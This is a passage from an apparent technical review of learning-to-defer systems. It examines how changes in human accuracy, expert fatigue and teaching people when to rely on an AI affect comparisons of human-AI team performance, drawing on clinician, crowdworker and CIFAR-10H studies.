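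The clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the model had ruled out a diagnosis. Some may still have read it that way, or the predictions still on screen may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. Clinicians rated the same kinds of case as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than without AI (1.17). Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether these subgroups differ.

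Clinicians always answered the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice during the survey could explain part of any change from the baseline. This order does not affect the comparison between the two groups that saw the AI, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

### How a small change in people can erase a lead

None of these studies compares two or more surrogate losses with the same participants. Bondi and colleagues used a threshold, Hemmer and colleagues compared confidence, and Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses. Pesenti and colleagues did use a surrogate loss in their galaxy experiment, but all the images came from a system trained with $L_{RS}$. These experiments therefore cannot show which loss is best, but they can show how much human accuracy may change, which is enough to test how easily such a change could erase one method's published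 lead over another.

In the earlier example with 1,000 X-rays, the system defers 400 and the human gets 352 of them right, an accuracy of 88%. The team gets 940 right in total. If a competing system that never defers gets 930 right, the deferring system leads by 1 percentage point. But if the human's accuracy on deferred cases falls by 2.5 points, to 85.5%, the human gets 342 right and the team gets 930, the same as the competing system.

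If the competing system also defers, the same fall hurts both. With $d_A$ and $d_B$ as the shares of cases that two systems defer, a fall of $\delta$ points in human accuracy reduces A's lead by

$$(d_A-d_B)\,\delta .$$

The table applies this to comparisons from Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 paper. The last column shows how far human accuracy would have to fall to erase the lead of $L_{CE}$ over confidence comparison.

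| Comparison | Deferred by $L_{CE}$ | Deferred by confidence comparison | Lead in points | Fall that erases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, imputed labels | 48% | 21% | 1.2 | 4.3 points |
| CIFAR-100, expert knows 50 classes | 25% | 13% | 1.9 | about 16 points |
| CIFAR-10, expert knows 5 classes | 29% | 28% | 0.9 | about 90 points |

The lead on CIFAR-10H is the most fragile because $L_{CE}$ defers more than twice as many images there. A 4.3-point fall in human accuracy is plausible, since the clinicians' accuracy fell by 7 points. Human accuracy could also rise after a deferral, as it did with the camera-trap photographs, which would favour the system that defers more.

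This calculation assumes that human accuracy changes equally under both systems. The galaxy experiment suggests this assumption may be wrong, because participants' accuracy depended on the mix of galaxies they saw. The same person could therefore perform differently under two losses that lead to the same number of deferrals but different mixes of cases, which would affect even the CIFAR-10 comparison in the last row.

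Comparing two losses live would not necessarily be expensive. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 4,000 test cases if the systems differ in correctness on 5% of them. At 40% deferral, each system would send people 1,600 cases, or 3,200 in total. Collecting one answer per case would take 40 sessions of 80 images, as in the camera-trap study, and cost £280 at that study's rate of £7 per session. Paying clinicians $50 to read nine cases, as in the treatment study, would cost about $18,000. Both figures are minimums because differences between people add noise, which raises the number of answers needed.

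### Skill that changes during a session

If the expert tires, the chance of being right $e(x)$ in the ideal rule becomes $e_t(x)$, where $t$ is the position of the case in the session, and the system should defer when

$$e_t(x)\geq\max_i\eta_i(x).$$

Suppose a classifier is 85% sure of its answer on an X-ray, and a radiologist is right on such images 90% of the time in the morning and 80% in the evening. The classifier should defer to the radiologist only in the morning. If the radiologist's accuracy instead fell from 95% to 88%, the classifier should defer all day. Drift in the radiologist's accuracy therefore changes the right decision only when that accuracy crosses the classifier's confidence.

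*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) extends $L_{CE}$ to this setting in two ways. One version learns a separate deferral output for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, to track whether the expert has recently been right. The network receives feedback on the expert only for deferred cases, so a system that rarely defers may not detect that a tired expert has recovered.

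The drift in the experiments is mostly simulated. The closest to observed drift comes from CIFAR-10H, whose raw data give each worker's 200 answers in order. Mou and colleagues found 18 of the 2,571 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session, and computed accuracy over time for three of them. The simulated expert follows that curve, so its chance of being right depends on the position in the session but not on the image. They also replayed the workers' real answers as a test.

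The table compares the recurrent version with $L_{CE}$ trained without time information. Gains are in points of system accuracy, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

| Worker | Pattern in the real answers | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a sharp fall | 3.3 | 3.8 (1.7–6.0) |
| 1004 | A short lapse, then recovery | 2.2 | 1.8 (0.5–3.3) |
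| 54 | Improves early, declines in the second half | 0.9 | 0.8 (not significant) |

The real answers support the simulation, but they do not independently test whether the system can anticipate drift. Mou and colleagues trained each system on a curve derived from the same 200 answers they later replayed, so the system had in effect learned when that worker would lapse. Information about the expert's recent answers added little, at most 0.36 points for the recurrent version in the simulated test. It would matter more for unexpected lapses, and a hospital would not know in advance when a particular radiologist's attention will fail. In a simulated test with an unexpected lapse, this information added as much as 0.58 points for worker 454.

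The three workers are also unusual, since only 0.7% of workers declined by more than 10 points, and worker 454, who gives the largest gain, did not meet CIFAR-10H's attention threshold.

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the accuracy drift from a 2021 study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents. That study measured how closely each resident's first report matched the final one, not whether the diagnosis was right. They rescaled the curve to the accuracy of the radiologists in CheXpert and found the drift too small to change the deferral decisions over a week. They then amplified the drift until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With this stronger drift, the average AU-ROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for the general group of residents and from 0.774 to 0.806 for the emergency department.

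Mou and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. Their intermediate step suggests that ordinary fatigue may have little effect on which cases a system should defer. But they cite a 2020 study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. These figures reflect only false alarms, so they do not show how much overall accuracy fell.

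The experts' drift on the hate-speech tweets is simulated. One expert declines steadily, one warms up and then tires, and one improves with practice. The recurrent version gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points. None of the paper's experiments used live participants. The fraud simulations limit how many cases an analyst gets but assume that workload doesn't affect accuracy, so neither approach measures what happens when a rejector sends a real person too much work.

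### A simulated learner and 150 people

People can also decide when to hand over a case. In a working paper on classification tasks, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) found that people and an AI model together beat the model alone when the model delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the model. The participants tried to follow a delegation strategy, but they judged their own ability poorly.

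Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people when to rely on an AI model by showing them selected examples of where it succeeds and fails. They tested the method on both simulated learners and real people, which allows a direct comparison of the two. The task was to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI was also simulated and did well on some topics and badly on others.

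The simulated learner starts with a habit, such as asking the AI whenever it is unsure. Each example teaches it whether to rely on the AI for similar questions, meaning those within a certain distance of the example. In one setting, the learner was usually more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often. Before any teaching, it was 16.7 points less accurate than a learner who always makes the best choice. After 30 examples, the gap fell to 6.4 points.

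That result assumes that the teaching method has information about where the learner makes mistakes and about its habits. When the method had neither kind of information and the learner also generalised imperfectly, the gap was still 15.1 points, with a spread of 4.0. The method also lacked this information in the study with people, so the fair prediction from the simulation was a small gain.

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2021 and assigned 50 to each of three groups. One group learned from nine examples that the method chose, and another learned from examples chosen by LIME, an older technique for explaining model predictions. The third received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Each worker then answered 15 questions. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers on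 a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Method's examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 ± 3.4 | 52.9 ± 3.4 | 57.6 ± 3.4 |
| Score when the person answered | 67.6 ± 4.7 | 56.9 ± 4.6 | 57.6 ± 4.7 |
| Score when the AI answered | 50.7 ± 4.7 | 48.1 ± 5.3 | 57.8 ± 4.9 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

The taught group scored 0.6 points higher overall than the untaught group, a difference well within the margin of error. Taught workers did better on the questions they answered themselves, but they handed the AI more questions that it got wrong. The untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, so the experiment may understate the value of teaching.

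Mozannar and colleagues read the workers' notes and judged that 25 of the 50 in the taught group had learned the right lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the others. Careful workers may learn and answer better, so the lessons may not explain the whole gap.

The simulated learner always acts on its lessons, whereas the workers often did not, even when they had written the right ones down. The paper's last simulation assumes perfect learning and uses the class-limited expert on CIFAR-10, who knows six classes. Four teaching images raised system accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while confidence comparison reached 95.5% and $L_{CE}$ reached 97.1%.
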